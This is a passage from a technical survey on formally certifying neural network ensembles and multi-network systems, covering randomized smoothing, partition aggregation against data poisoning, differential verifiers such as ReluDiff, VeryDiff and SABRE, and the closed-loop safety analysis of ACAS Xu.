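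The guarantee is statistical as well. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten errors. This risk is small for an image classifier, and more samples can reduce it, but an UNSAT answer is meant to be certain.

### Averaging out the effect of noise

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why an ensemble should suit this method. They average the logits of networks that differ only in their random seeds. Noise makes each member's margin fluctuate, and some of the fluctuations cancel in the average. If $\zeta$ is the correlation between members, the variance of the average for $k$ members, relative to that of one member, is

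$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

which approaches $\zeta$ as $k$ grows.

Suppose there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability of the right class is then $\Phi(m/s)$, so the radius is $\sigma m/s$. If $\zeta$ were 0.3, three members would multiply the radius by about 1.4, ten by about 1.6, and any number by at most about 1.8. This fits the experiments, in which three to five members produced most of the improvement. If the members are wrong on average, however, averaging makes the ensemble wrong more consistently.

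Horváth and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, ensembles of ten 110-layer networks had an average certified radius 3 to 21 per cent larger than that of a single network, depending on the training method. This average can rise because easy images gain a lot of radius, even if hard images gain nothing. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises the measure. Horváth and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with at least a given radius. With the simplest training method, the ensemble raised it from 22.0 to 29.8 per cent at a radius of 1. The researchers tested 500 images, so each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

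Unlike many ensemble papers, this one also compares ensembles with single networks at similar cost. Three 20-layer networks had a larger average certified radius than one 110-layer network, with only 47 per cent as many parameters. With a stronger training method, five small networks were needed to beat the large one, and they had 79 per cent as many parameters. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network, so that it used as many evaluations as the ensemble, helped little at most radii, because extra copies improve the estimate of $p$ but do not raise $p$ itself, as an ensemble can. The single network did better only at the largest radii, which the ensemble could not certify with fewer copies.

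Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation further by evaluating the members in a fixed order and stopping if the first few agree. For ten large networks, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81 per cent of the gain in average radius and took less than a third of the time. The certificates are valid because smoothing samples the output of the whole procedure, including the decision about when to stop. The similar cascade that Mangal and colleagues proved unsound relied instead on certificates for individual members.

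They also draw the noisy copies in stages, starting with 100 and continuing only if the result is still unclear. Together, the two methods reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 55 for a radius chosen in advance, so certifying ten networks could take less time than certifying one in the usual way. Drawing copies in stages isn't an advantage specific to ensembles, since it also reduces the number of samples for a single network, by a factor of up to about 33.

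### Training members to respond differently

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, study which members combine well. Let $m_j(x)$ be member $j$'s probability for the correct class minus its probability for some wrong class, and let $\beta$ limit how quickly the gradients of the members' probabilities can change. They prove that an equally weighted ensemble of $N$ members is robust within a Euclidean radius $r$ if, for every wrong class,

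$$\Bigl\|\frac1N\sum_j\nabla m_j(x)\Bigr\|_2\;\le\;\frac1r\cdot\frac1N\sum_j m_j(x)-\beta r .$$

The left-hand side is small when the members' gradients point in different directions. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they are parallel, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. With leads of 0.5 and $\beta=0$, the ensemble would be robust up to a radius of 0.5 if the gradients were parallel, up to 0.71 if they were at right angles, and at any radius if they were opposite.

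Yang and colleagues call diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary" for a robust ensemble, but the sufficient and necessary conditions they prove are different inequalities. The sufficient condition has $-\beta r$ where the necessary one has $+\beta r$, and the theorem doesn't determine whether an ensemble that meets only the necessary condition is robust. The range between the two conditions is wide in practice. They prove that smoothing the members' probabilities makes $\beta$ at most $2/\sigma^2$, which is 8 for $\sigma=0.5$. At that value, the sufficient condition fails at every radius above 0.35, because no lead can exceed 1. They therefore use the theorem to guide training and obtain the certificates by ordinary sampling.

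Their training method, DRT, penalises pairs of members whose gradients point the same way or whose margins are small. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, a three-member ensemble trained with DRT reached a certified accuracy of 30.3 per cent, compared with 24.2 for an ordinary ensemble and 21.9 for one network. On ImageNet, DRT helped only at larger radii. At a radius of 2, certified accuracy rose from 28.2 to 30.4 per cent, but at a radius of 0.5 it fell from 50.2 to 46.6.

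Yang and colleagues describe the gain from ordinary ensembles as negligible, usually less than 2 percentage points. But in their own results, averaging three networks trained only on noisy images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 23.1 to 29.2 per cent, a gain similar to the one Horváth and colleagues found with ten. Averaging seems to help less when the individual networks already resist noise well.

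### CEAR and the results since 2021

In June 2026, Sadig and colleagues combined smoothing with several other defences in CEAR. They train five networks to imitate the softened probabilities of a teacher network, each with a different softening temperature and, in the full version, a different amount of noise. One version of CEAR takes the geometric median of their outputs, which limits the influence of a single extreme member. Another gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy on separate images.

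The table shows the certified accuracy (%) of one network and of an ensemble on CIFAR-10. All the networks have 110 layers. The first two rows are for $\sigma=0.5$, and the others use the best noise level for each radius. The last row also uses the best version of CEAR for each radius.

| Source | Ensemble and training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | Ten, noisy images | 42.2 → 49.8 | 22.0 → 29.8 | 10.8 → 15.0 |
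| Horváth and colleagues | Ten, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 48.8 → 49.4 | 36.0 → 38.6 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Three, noisy images | 47.4 → 53.6 | 23.1 → 29.2 | 13.6 → 15.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | Three, with attacks during training and DRT | 54.4 → 60.2 | 34.8 → 39.5 | 21.9 → 30.3 |
| Sadig and colleagues | Five, CEAR | 38 → 51 | 15 → 25 | 6 → 15 |

CEAR improves a lot on its own single-network baseline, but that baseline is weak. Yang and colleagues got better results from one network trained on noisy images, and their plain average of three such networks matched or beat CEAR at all three radii. Comparisons between papers are rough because the training details and test images may differ, but CEAR's results still do not show progress since 2021. Sadig and colleagues cite Yang's paper but do not compare CEAR with DRT or test a single network that uses the same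 amount of compute.

Some of the CEAR figures also need checking. On TinyImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7 per cent at a radius of 0.4 to 9 per cent at 0.5. That is impossible for one classifier, because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

### One vote for each part of the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects against this by dividing the data into $k$ parts that share no examples and training one member on each part. The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes, even if that class has no majority.

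A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by $k$. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part and at most one member's vote. Altering an example can change two votes, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one that may belong to a different part.

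Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The decision cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 31 of 50 members vote for cat, 12 for dog and 7 for other animals, and cat wins ties. The gap is 19, so the certificate covers nine changed votes. In the worst case, each change turns a vote for cat into a vote for dog. After nine changes, cat still wins 22 to 21, but after ten it can lose.

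This certificate is exact, with no chance of sampling error, and it applies to the deployed ensemble itself. It requires reproducible training, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* gives a reason to think the method is hard to improve on. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the members learn from as little data as possible.

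Levine and Feizi have a second version that defends against attackers who can change only labels. Each member can learn from all the images but uses only the labels from its own part. Images are assigned to parts without using their labels, so one false label changes at most one vote. The median in the table is the number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

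| Dataset and attack | Members | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Median changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, images added or removed | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, images added or removed | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
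| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of members, so a strong guarantee needs many members. But each additional member leaves less data for the others. With 3,000 members, each digit classifier learns from about 20 images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 members made the ensemble less accurate and reduced the median certificate, because the members agreed less often.

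Agreement between members helps against poisoning, even though differences between them help against attacks on inputs. Separating the data already prevents one bad example from affecting several members, so the more they agree on an image, the larger the vote gap. The 50-member ensemble reached the maximum possible median guarantee of 25 changed labels, which requires a nearly unanimous vote on at least half of the images.

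### Counting how many labels it takes to change a vote

The vote-gap calculation assumes that one false label in any member's part of the data can change that member's vote to any class. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this assumption with an analysis of each member. The method, EnsembleCert (April 2026), first finds the smallest number of false labels that would make a given member choose a given class. It then finds the set of changed votes that would make another class win with the fewest false labels in total.

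For example, suppose an ensemble has five members and two classes, with four members voting for cat and one for dog. An attacker has to change two votes, so the vote gap alone certifies the prediction against one false label. If changing any cat vote takes at least ten false labels, the attacker needs at least 20, and EnsembleCert certifies the prediction against 19.

Even with many members and classes, finding the smallest successful attack does not require an exponential search. The paper proves that it is enough to find, for each rival class, the smallest attack that lets it overtake the original winner, even if some third class ends up ahead of both. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which also arises for boosted trees, but it is easy here because each changed vote narrows the gap by only one or two votes. The running time grows with the square of the number of members.

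The improvement is largest for ensembles with few members, where the vote gap gives little information. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with ten members certified predictions against a median number of false labels up to 26.5 per cent higher than the vote gap did with 1,000 members. Training hundreds of networks on tiny parts of the data may therefore be unnecessary.

However, the main results are for infinitely wide networks. These are equivalent to kernel methods, a simpler kind of model, so the paper can compute exact certificates for the members in polynomial time. It also tests networks of finite width, but there it relies on an existing method that bounds how far the weights can move during training, and those bounds quickly become too loose to be useful, especially with more than two classes. The votes can be combined efficiently, so the difficulty is again in analysing a single network.

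### Did these methods replace solver-based proofs?

Certification researchers have not neglected ensembles in general. Certificates against poisoning usually come from ensembles, and the EnsembleCert paper describes partition aggregation as the state of the art. A developer who uses this method builds an ensemble to get the guarantee. In smoothing, Horváth et al. and Yang et al. both used ensembles to get the best certified results reported at the time, on ImageNet as well as on small images.

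Until about 2021, there was little research on certifying ensembles, whether with smoothing or with solvers. Yang and colleagues wrote that year that all existing certified defences focused on single models, though their own survey of related work lists two exceptions, RobBoost (2019) and SWEEN (2020), a smoothing method for weighted ensembles. Horváth and colleagues add that SWEEN's guarantees describe average behaviour and do not certify individual inputs with high confidence.

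The later success of smoothing may have drawn researchers away from solver-based proofs, but none of these papers gives that as a reason. Horváth and colleagues note that probabilistic methods can certify larger models than deterministic ones. From 2019, anyone who wanted a guarantee for an ensemble of large image classifiers had a practical method and little reason to wait for solvers to improve.

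For small ensembles in safety-critical systems, a solver-based proof has no close substitute. Smoothing certifies Euclidean balls around individual inputs, whereas a property of an aircraft controller usually has to hold for a whole range of encounters. The developer would also have to replace a fast, predictable controller with one that evaluates many noisy copies of each input before deciding and sometimes abstains. Partition aggregation limits the effect of bad training data but proves nothing about how the finished ensemble responds to a changed input. The networks in these systems are also among the few that solvers can already handle reliably.

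## Methods for comparing several networks in one proof

A solver-based proof about a small ensemble has to cover several networks at once. The closest existing technique is relational verification, which proves properties that compare several runs of one network or runs of different networks. These properties include mutual errors in pairs or triples of ensemble members. But researchers designed most relational methods for closely similar runs, and the runs of different ensemble members may not be similar.

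### One network run twice, or two networks run once

Local robustness fixes one input and varies the other. Global robustness lets both vary. A network $N$ has this property in an input region $\Omega$ if, for its output $\ell$,

$$\forall x,x'\in\Omega:\;\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|N_\ell(x)-N_\ell(x')|\le\delta .$$

Monotonicity also compares two runs of one network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) classifies such properties as hyperproperties, which relate several runs to each other. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses small hand-built networks to encode monotonicity, global robustness and a form of fairness, so that ordinary verifiers can check these properties.

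A classifier that uses more than one class cannot give every pair of close inputs the same class, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* therefore uses a weaker definition of global robustness, which counts a pair of close inputs as a violation only if the network assigns them to different classes, both with high softmax confidence.

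Equivalence checking compares two networks on the same input. Developers often compress a network by pruning neurons or storing the weights with less precision, and want to prove that the new outputs stay within some $\varepsilon$ of the old ones throughout an input region. This is called differential verification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly compares a network with a circuit, a small part of the same network meant to reproduce its behaviour. It stacks the two on a shared input layer and bounds the distance between their logits.

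Verifying an ensemble looks more like checking equivalence than checking global robustness, because the members are different networks that receive the same input. However, a compressed network starts as a copy of the original, while ensemble members usually start from different random weights.

### Tracking the difference

Suppose that, for the same input $x$ between $-1$ and 1, one network outputs $x$ and another outputs $x+0.1$. The second output is always 0.1 larger than the first. The first ranges from $-1$ to 1 and the second from $-0.9$ to 1.1. These ranges alone would allow a difference as large as $1.1-(-1)=2.1$, but that would require $x$ to be 1 in the second network and $-1$ in the first.

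A verifier can avoid this error by bounding the difference itself, layer by layer. Take a connection with weight $w$ in the first network and $w'$ in the second, and constants $b$ and $b'$. If $v$ is the value entering the first network's layer and $d$ is how much larger the second network's value is, the difference after the layer is

$$w'd+(w'-w)\,v+(b'-b).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference this layer introduces. In the example, both networks receive the same input, so $d=0$, and their weights are equal, so only 0.1 remains.

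Bound propagation on a merged network would also get this right, because the $x$ terms cancel. Tracking differences gives tighter limits once there are ReLUs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, separate ranges give limits of $-1$ and 1.1. Linear relaxation of the merged network, with the best possible slopes, gives $-0.45$ and 0.55. Tracking the difference gives the exact limits, 0 and 0.1, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

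### ReluDiff

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) presents a verifier built on this idea. It requires two networks with the same structure, so that each neuron has a counterpart. Each ReLU in a pair can be always active, always inactive or unstable, and ReluDiff has a rule for each of the nine combinations.

If the final limits on the difference between the two networks are too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input and tries again on each half. It picks the input with the largest product of range width and difference between the two networks' gradients. An input that affects both networks strongly but equally is a poor choice, because splitting it barely tightens the limits.

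As a basic check, Paulsen and colleagues merged a network with an identical copy and tried to prove with existing tools that the outputs match. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, which is incomplete, could not prove it. ReluDiff took less than a second. The researchers then rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits and posed 842 equivalence queries. ReluDiff proved 745, and ReluVal, the best of the other tools, proved 413. For one property of 42 ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff finished all 42 proofs in 47 seconds after examining about 66,000 subregions. ReluVal proved only 34 in over six hours, after examining more than 66 million.

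Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights very little, which makes conditions nearly ideal for the method. Even so, it proved only 22 of 100 properties on a digit classifier with 4,096 ReLUs when every pixel could change by three grey levels.

### VeryDiff and the problem with comparing classes

ReluDiff often replaces an unstable neuron's output with constant limits. Its successor NeuroDiff uses linear relaxations, which *SimCert* (2026) describes as more precise. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced VeryDiff in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. It carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The zonotopes share the same input variables, so VeryDiff tracks which values can occur together. When it splits the input region, the split applies to both networks.

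VeryDiff proved equivalence on 352 of 701 queries comparing a digit classifier with a version that had 5 per cent of its neurons pruned, while $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 175 on a merged network and Marabou proved 10. Without the third zonotope, VeryDiff proved only 23. The comparison understates $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN's performance, because Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor thread and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs. Even so, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62.

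These results concern the size of the difference between outputs. For queries about whether both networks choose the same class, tracking the difference made VeryDiff slightly worse. It proved 885 queries with tracking and 895 without it on one set of digit benchmarks, and 1,401 with tracking and 1,433 without it on another.

For example, suppose the two networks' leads for cat over dog never differ by more than 0.2. If the verifier has proved only that the first network scores cat above dog, that network's lead may be close to 0. The second network's lead may then be close to $-0.2$, so the bound on the difference doesn't prove that the second network also scores cat above dog. If the first network's lead is at least 0.6, the second's is at least 0.4, and both networks score cat above dog.

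Teuber and colleagues therefore require the two networks to predict the same class only where the first is confident. If the first network's softmax probability for a class is at least $p$, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 2.2 for $p=0.9$. On small classifiers of particle jets, VeryDiff proved 77 queries of this kind, while $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 18.

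An ensemble's decision is also a choice between classes, and it is hardest to verify in regions where the margins are small. A bound on the difference between members helps least in those regions.

### Two inputs for one network

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts VeryDiff to global robustness in a tool called TwoSafe, which compares two runs on nearby inputs. Using the same input variables for both runs would be unsound, because the proof would cover only identical inputs. With entirely separate variables, the analysis would ignore the limit on how far apart the inputs can be. TwoSafe therefore combines shared and separate variables. For an input between 0 and 1 and a permitted difference of 0.1, it starts both inputs at 0.5, shifts them together by up to 0.45 in either direction, and then shifts each separately by up to 0.05. Each input can then take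 any value in the range, and the two never differ by more than 0.1. The previous verifier for this property handled 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handles 500 in one layer or six layers of 50.

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, also compares runs of one network. Its starting point is similar to that of *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), which links two copies of a network by a variable at every hidden neuron that stands for the difference between the copies. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs to a ReLU in the two runs, and $\Delta y$ the difference between its outputs. If $\Delta x$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, RaVeN uses the relaxation

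$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta x)}{u-l}\;\le\;\Delta y\;\le\;\frac{u\,(\Delta x-l)}{u-l},$$

and tightens it where it knows more about the individual runs. If the ReLU is inactive in both, for instance, $\Delta y$ is 0. RaVeN is fast but incomplete, because it never splits a query into cases.

### Branch and bound on differences

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing splits. Its verifier, SABRE, splits on the difference variables, which the paper calls relational neurons, instead of on individual ReLUs. Each split separates the case where the neuron's input is larger in the first run from the case where it is larger in the second.

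The true $\Delta y$ always lies between 0 and $\Delta x$, but with $\Delta x$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1, RaVeN's constraints allow $\Delta y$ to be anything from $-0.05$ to 0.05 even when $\Delta x$ is 0. Once a split fixes the sign of $\Delta x$, the verifier can impose the limits 0 and $\Delta x$ directly. In Fukuda and colleagues' tiny example network, splitting one ReLU limits the output difference to between $-0.15$ and 0.15, while splitting the corresponding relational neuron raises the lower limit to $-0.067$.

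SABRE first runs RaVeN. If RaVeN cannot rule out an output difference above $\delta$, SABRE runs the network on the suspicious pair of inputs and stops if the violation is real. If it is not, SABRE splits a relational neuron, solves a linear programme for each case and repeats. To choose the neuron, it uses the dual of the linear programme, a second optimisation problem whose value bounds that of the first. The dual's value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can estimate the benefit of a split by recomputing only that neuron's terms.

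Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, with networks ranging from small ACAS Xu networks to convolutional image classifiers with up to 9,518 neurons. The time limits per problem were 420 seconds for ACAS Xu, 600 for digits and between 1,800 and 7,200 for the others. The table compares SABRE with two variants that split ordinary ReLUs and one that picks relational neurons at random. All four run RaVeN first, so their columns count only the additional problems they solved.

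| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS (ReLU splits) | DualIS (ReLU splits) | Random relational splits | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| Digits, dense | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
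| Total | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. RaVeN is much quicker when it succeeds, taking about 3 seconds on ACAS Xu. SABRE's time advantage over ReLU splitting varies. The next table gives average times as a percentage of the time limit, with timeouts counted as 100. It covers the problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

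| Benchmark | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 88 | 89 | 34 |
| Digits, dense | 79 | 73 | 31 |
| Digits, convolutional | 89 | 91 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 69 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 61 | 67 | 51 |

SABRE did worse on CIFAR-10 because of the verification problems with the smallest permitted difference between inputs. With a difference of 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each ReLU-splitting variant solved 16. With 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and each variant solved 4. When the two runs are almost identical, the limits on $\Delta x$ are already narrow, so splitting them gains little. Fukuda and colleagues also point to the large number of unstable ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network.

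For the image networks, the "global" proofs cover only pairs of inputs that both lie within 12/256 of the same image in every pixel. SABRE is also incomplete, because it never splits on whether the ReLU is active in each run, and the exact value of $\Delta y$ depends on this even when $\Delta x$ is known to be positive. The results show that relational splits usually beat ReLU splits within this framework, but they don't show that SABRE is the best verifier for the task, because the baselines do not include $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN or TwoSafe.

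### Would difference tracking help with ensembles?

None of these papers tests separately initialised networks, so we have to infer the answer. The first obstacle is that such networks have no matching neurons. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) notes that even two networks that compute the same function can arrange their neurons differently if they were trained from different random weights.

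The two-neuron function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows how VeryDiff's bounds depend on which neurons it pairs. Suppose two members both compute this function but store the neurons in opposite orders. Their outputs are always equal, but if VeryDiff pairs the neurons in stored order, its rule for two unstable neurons only bounds the output difference between $-2$ and 2. Ordinary zonotopes bound each output between 0 and 1, so the outputs can differ by at most 1. If one member's neurons are swapped first, VeryDiff gets the exact difference, 0.

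A verifier could therefore reorder the neurons before starting, without changing what a network computes. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how to find a good order by matching neurons that respond similarly to data or have similar weights. But it also reports that mismatches can remain after a good alignment. Real ensemble members, unlike those in the example, also do not compute the same function.

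Tests by Teuber and colleagues on small rice classifiers partly show how similar the networks must be. Difference tracking helped most when the absolute differences between two networks' weights totalled less than 100. Their largest network with two hidden layers has about 7,000 weights, so an average difference of 0.1 per weight would total about 700. Independently trained ensemble members probably differ by more than that, even after alignment. The benefit also shrank in networks with four hidden layers.

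A more basic problem is that difference tracking prevents errors that arise when a verifier subtracts one network's output from another's, whereas an averaging ensemble adds the outputs. The method may therefore gain little for such an ensemble. If two members are nearly identical, they reach their smallest margins at nearly the same input, so adding their separate bounds loses little precision. If they are very different, adding the bounds can lose a lot, but their difference is then hard to bound.

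It suits some questions about ensembles better. In the replacement queries of Kovács and colleagues, the two ensembles share four members. These cancel when one ensemble's summed logits are subtracted from the other's, so the difference depends only on the old and new members. If the lead of the original ensemble's top class over every other class is always larger than the change this swap can cause, the decision cannot change.

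Comparing networks in one proof should also help more when ensemble members share layers or a starting point. If five members have two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and share the first, the verifier must consider 300 ReLUs instead of 500. Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network still have neurons that correspond to each other, much like those of a network and its compressed copy. But such members are also more likely to make the same mistakes, so a developer might have to give up some of the ensemble's robustness to make it easier to verify.

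The relational property most like a vote may be one that involves a single network. A universal adversarial perturbation is one change that makes a network misclassify many different inputs. For an image $x_i$ and a change $r$, the first layer computes

$$W(x_i+r)+b \;=\; Wr+(b+Wx_i).$$

Running one network on ten images with the same change $r$ added to each is equivalent to running ten networks on the input $r$, where the networks differ only in their first-layer constants. Finding how many images the change can cause the network to misclassify is therefore close to finding how many ensemble members can err at once. According to Fukuda and colleagues, a verifier called RABBit already applies branch and bound to the image version of this problem, splitting individual ReLUs. Extending it to members with different weights would be a natural next experiment.

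### What an ensemble verifier would need

A verifier designed for ensembles should apply every input split to all members at once. Suppose three members vote on inputs $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Member A errs only below $-0.5$, B only above 0.5, and C only between $-0.2$ and 0.2. No member is robust over the whole range, so counting the members certified individually can't prove the vote robust. Splitting the range at $-0.35$ and 0.35 does prove it, because at least two members are right throughout each of the three parts. ReluDiff and VeryDiff already share input splits between two networks, and any verifier that splits the input of a merged network shares those splits among all members.

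Image networks have too many inputs for this, but a split on one member's neuron can help bound the others. If a first-layer neuron in member A is active only when $x$ is positive, the verifier can assume that $x$ is positive when it bounds B and C in the case where that neuron is active. A linear programme for the merged network applies this restriction automatically, because all the constraints refer to the same input.

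The verifier should also focus on members whose votes can still change the result. Once three of five members are provably right in some part of the ball, it can discard that part, even if it has proved nothing about the other two. If only two are provably right, it should split on neurons in the remaining three. No published verifier appears to choose splits this way, but one could be built from existing methods. The certificate-counting rule of Mangal and colleagues could determine when to stop in each part, and a dual estimate like SABRE's could rank the splits if it measured their effect on the vote instead of on an output difference.

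The rule that combines the networks' outputs needs to be handled exactly. Exact encodings exist for majority voting and averaged logits, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express both, but verifiers have supported them less consistently. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues had to add a layer with one output for every ordered pair of classes (100 for ten classes) because $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN did not accept the linear output constraints they needed. Only incomplete methods exist so far for averaged probabilities. Whatever the rule, the verifier should check each supposed counterexample on the deployed ensemble, as SABRE checks its candidate pairs on the network.

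Finally, developers retrain and replace members, and a verifier should not have to start again each time. Members don't interact until their outputs are combined, so when one changes, the verifier can keep its bounds on the others over the same input region and compute new bounds only for the changed member. Published work on reuse, however, deals with updates to a single network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) verifies an updated network by starting the search from the tree of splits that worked for the old one, provided the architecture is the same. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) has a faster method for updates that change only the last layer, which could suit members that share all their earlier layers.

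Reusing a proof works best when the network changes little. *MUC-G4* (2025) reused parts of a proof on a compressed network and found they remained useful more often after quantisation than after pruning. If an ensemble member is replaced by an independently trained network, the new neurons are unrelated to the old ones, so the old splits on that member's neurons would be of little use.

Some of the verifier's earlier results about the other members would still hold. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the verifier records combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out, so that later queries can skip them. If it ruled out a combination involving only members A and B because no input in the ball produces it, that combination remains impossible however member E changes. If it ruled out the combination because the ensemble's decision was safe there,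 it has to check the case again, since the old member E may have contributed to that decision.

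## Systems whose networks are chained, switched or interacting

An ensemble's members read the same input and don't affect one another before the combination rule is applied. Many other systems contain several networks that affect one another. In a chain, one network's output becomes another's input. In a switched system, a rule selects which network runs next. In an interacting system, several networks act on a shared environment, and each one's actions change what the others receive.

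A chain that runs only once needs no new kind of verifier, because a script can join its networks end to end into one deeper network, as the designers of several VNN-COMP benchmarks did. But a chain is less forgiving than a vote. If each of $d$ links fails independently with probability $V_1$, and no later link repairs an earlier mistake, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the chain's failure probability as

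$$V_d=1-(1-V_1)^d .$$

If five networks each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, a chain that needs all five to work fails 41 per cent of the time, while a majority vote among them fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

Systems that run repeatedly raise a further problem because each output affects later inputs. Researchers call a property of one network evaluation open-loop and a property of the whole system over time closed-loop. Nearly all the proofs described so far concern open-loop properties.

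### Forty-five networks and the switches between them

ACAS Xu has 45 networks because its designers fixed two of the system's seven inputs and trained a separate network for each combination of their values, as *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) explains. These inputs are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The system runs once a second, so each advisory helps determine which network runs a second later.

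Bak and Tran point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) that the usual open-loop properties do not prove that the aircraft avoid each other. For example, the property about an intruder directly ahead requires only that the network advise some turn. Suppose the network used after a left turn always advised right, and the one used after a right turn always advised left. Both would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would zigzag straight towards the intruder.

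To check the whole switched system, Bak and Tran round each state to a point on a grid before the network runs, so that only finitely many network inputs are possible. They then work backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into small pieces.
2. For each piece and each possible last advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
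3. Run each of the five networks that could have been in use on the grid points in that earlier set, and keep the states where it gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the piece unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts operating.

To handle the switches, the method only adds a loop over five networks at each step. It also works for any architecture because it runs the networks instead of analysing their weights.

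For the full range of speeds, the search covered about 1.27 million pieces and usually found a collision within a minute. The collisions also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. This happened even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

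Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision in the original system. The proof does not cover the original system even at the higher speeds, because a collision could start between grid points. A developer who wanted the guarantee would therefore have to deploy the rounding too.

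Random simulation would have missed most of these failures. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically as well as horizontally, there was an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about one in 21 million.

Earlier researchers had needed 227 hours of processor time to prove the safety of a simpler horizontal system with smaller networks and fixed speeds. Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds on the larger networks at the same speeds. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead allows for random variation in how the aircraft move. It uses a verifier to find which advisories are possible in each region of states, then bounds the probability of a collision.

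### Single-network proofs that do cover switching

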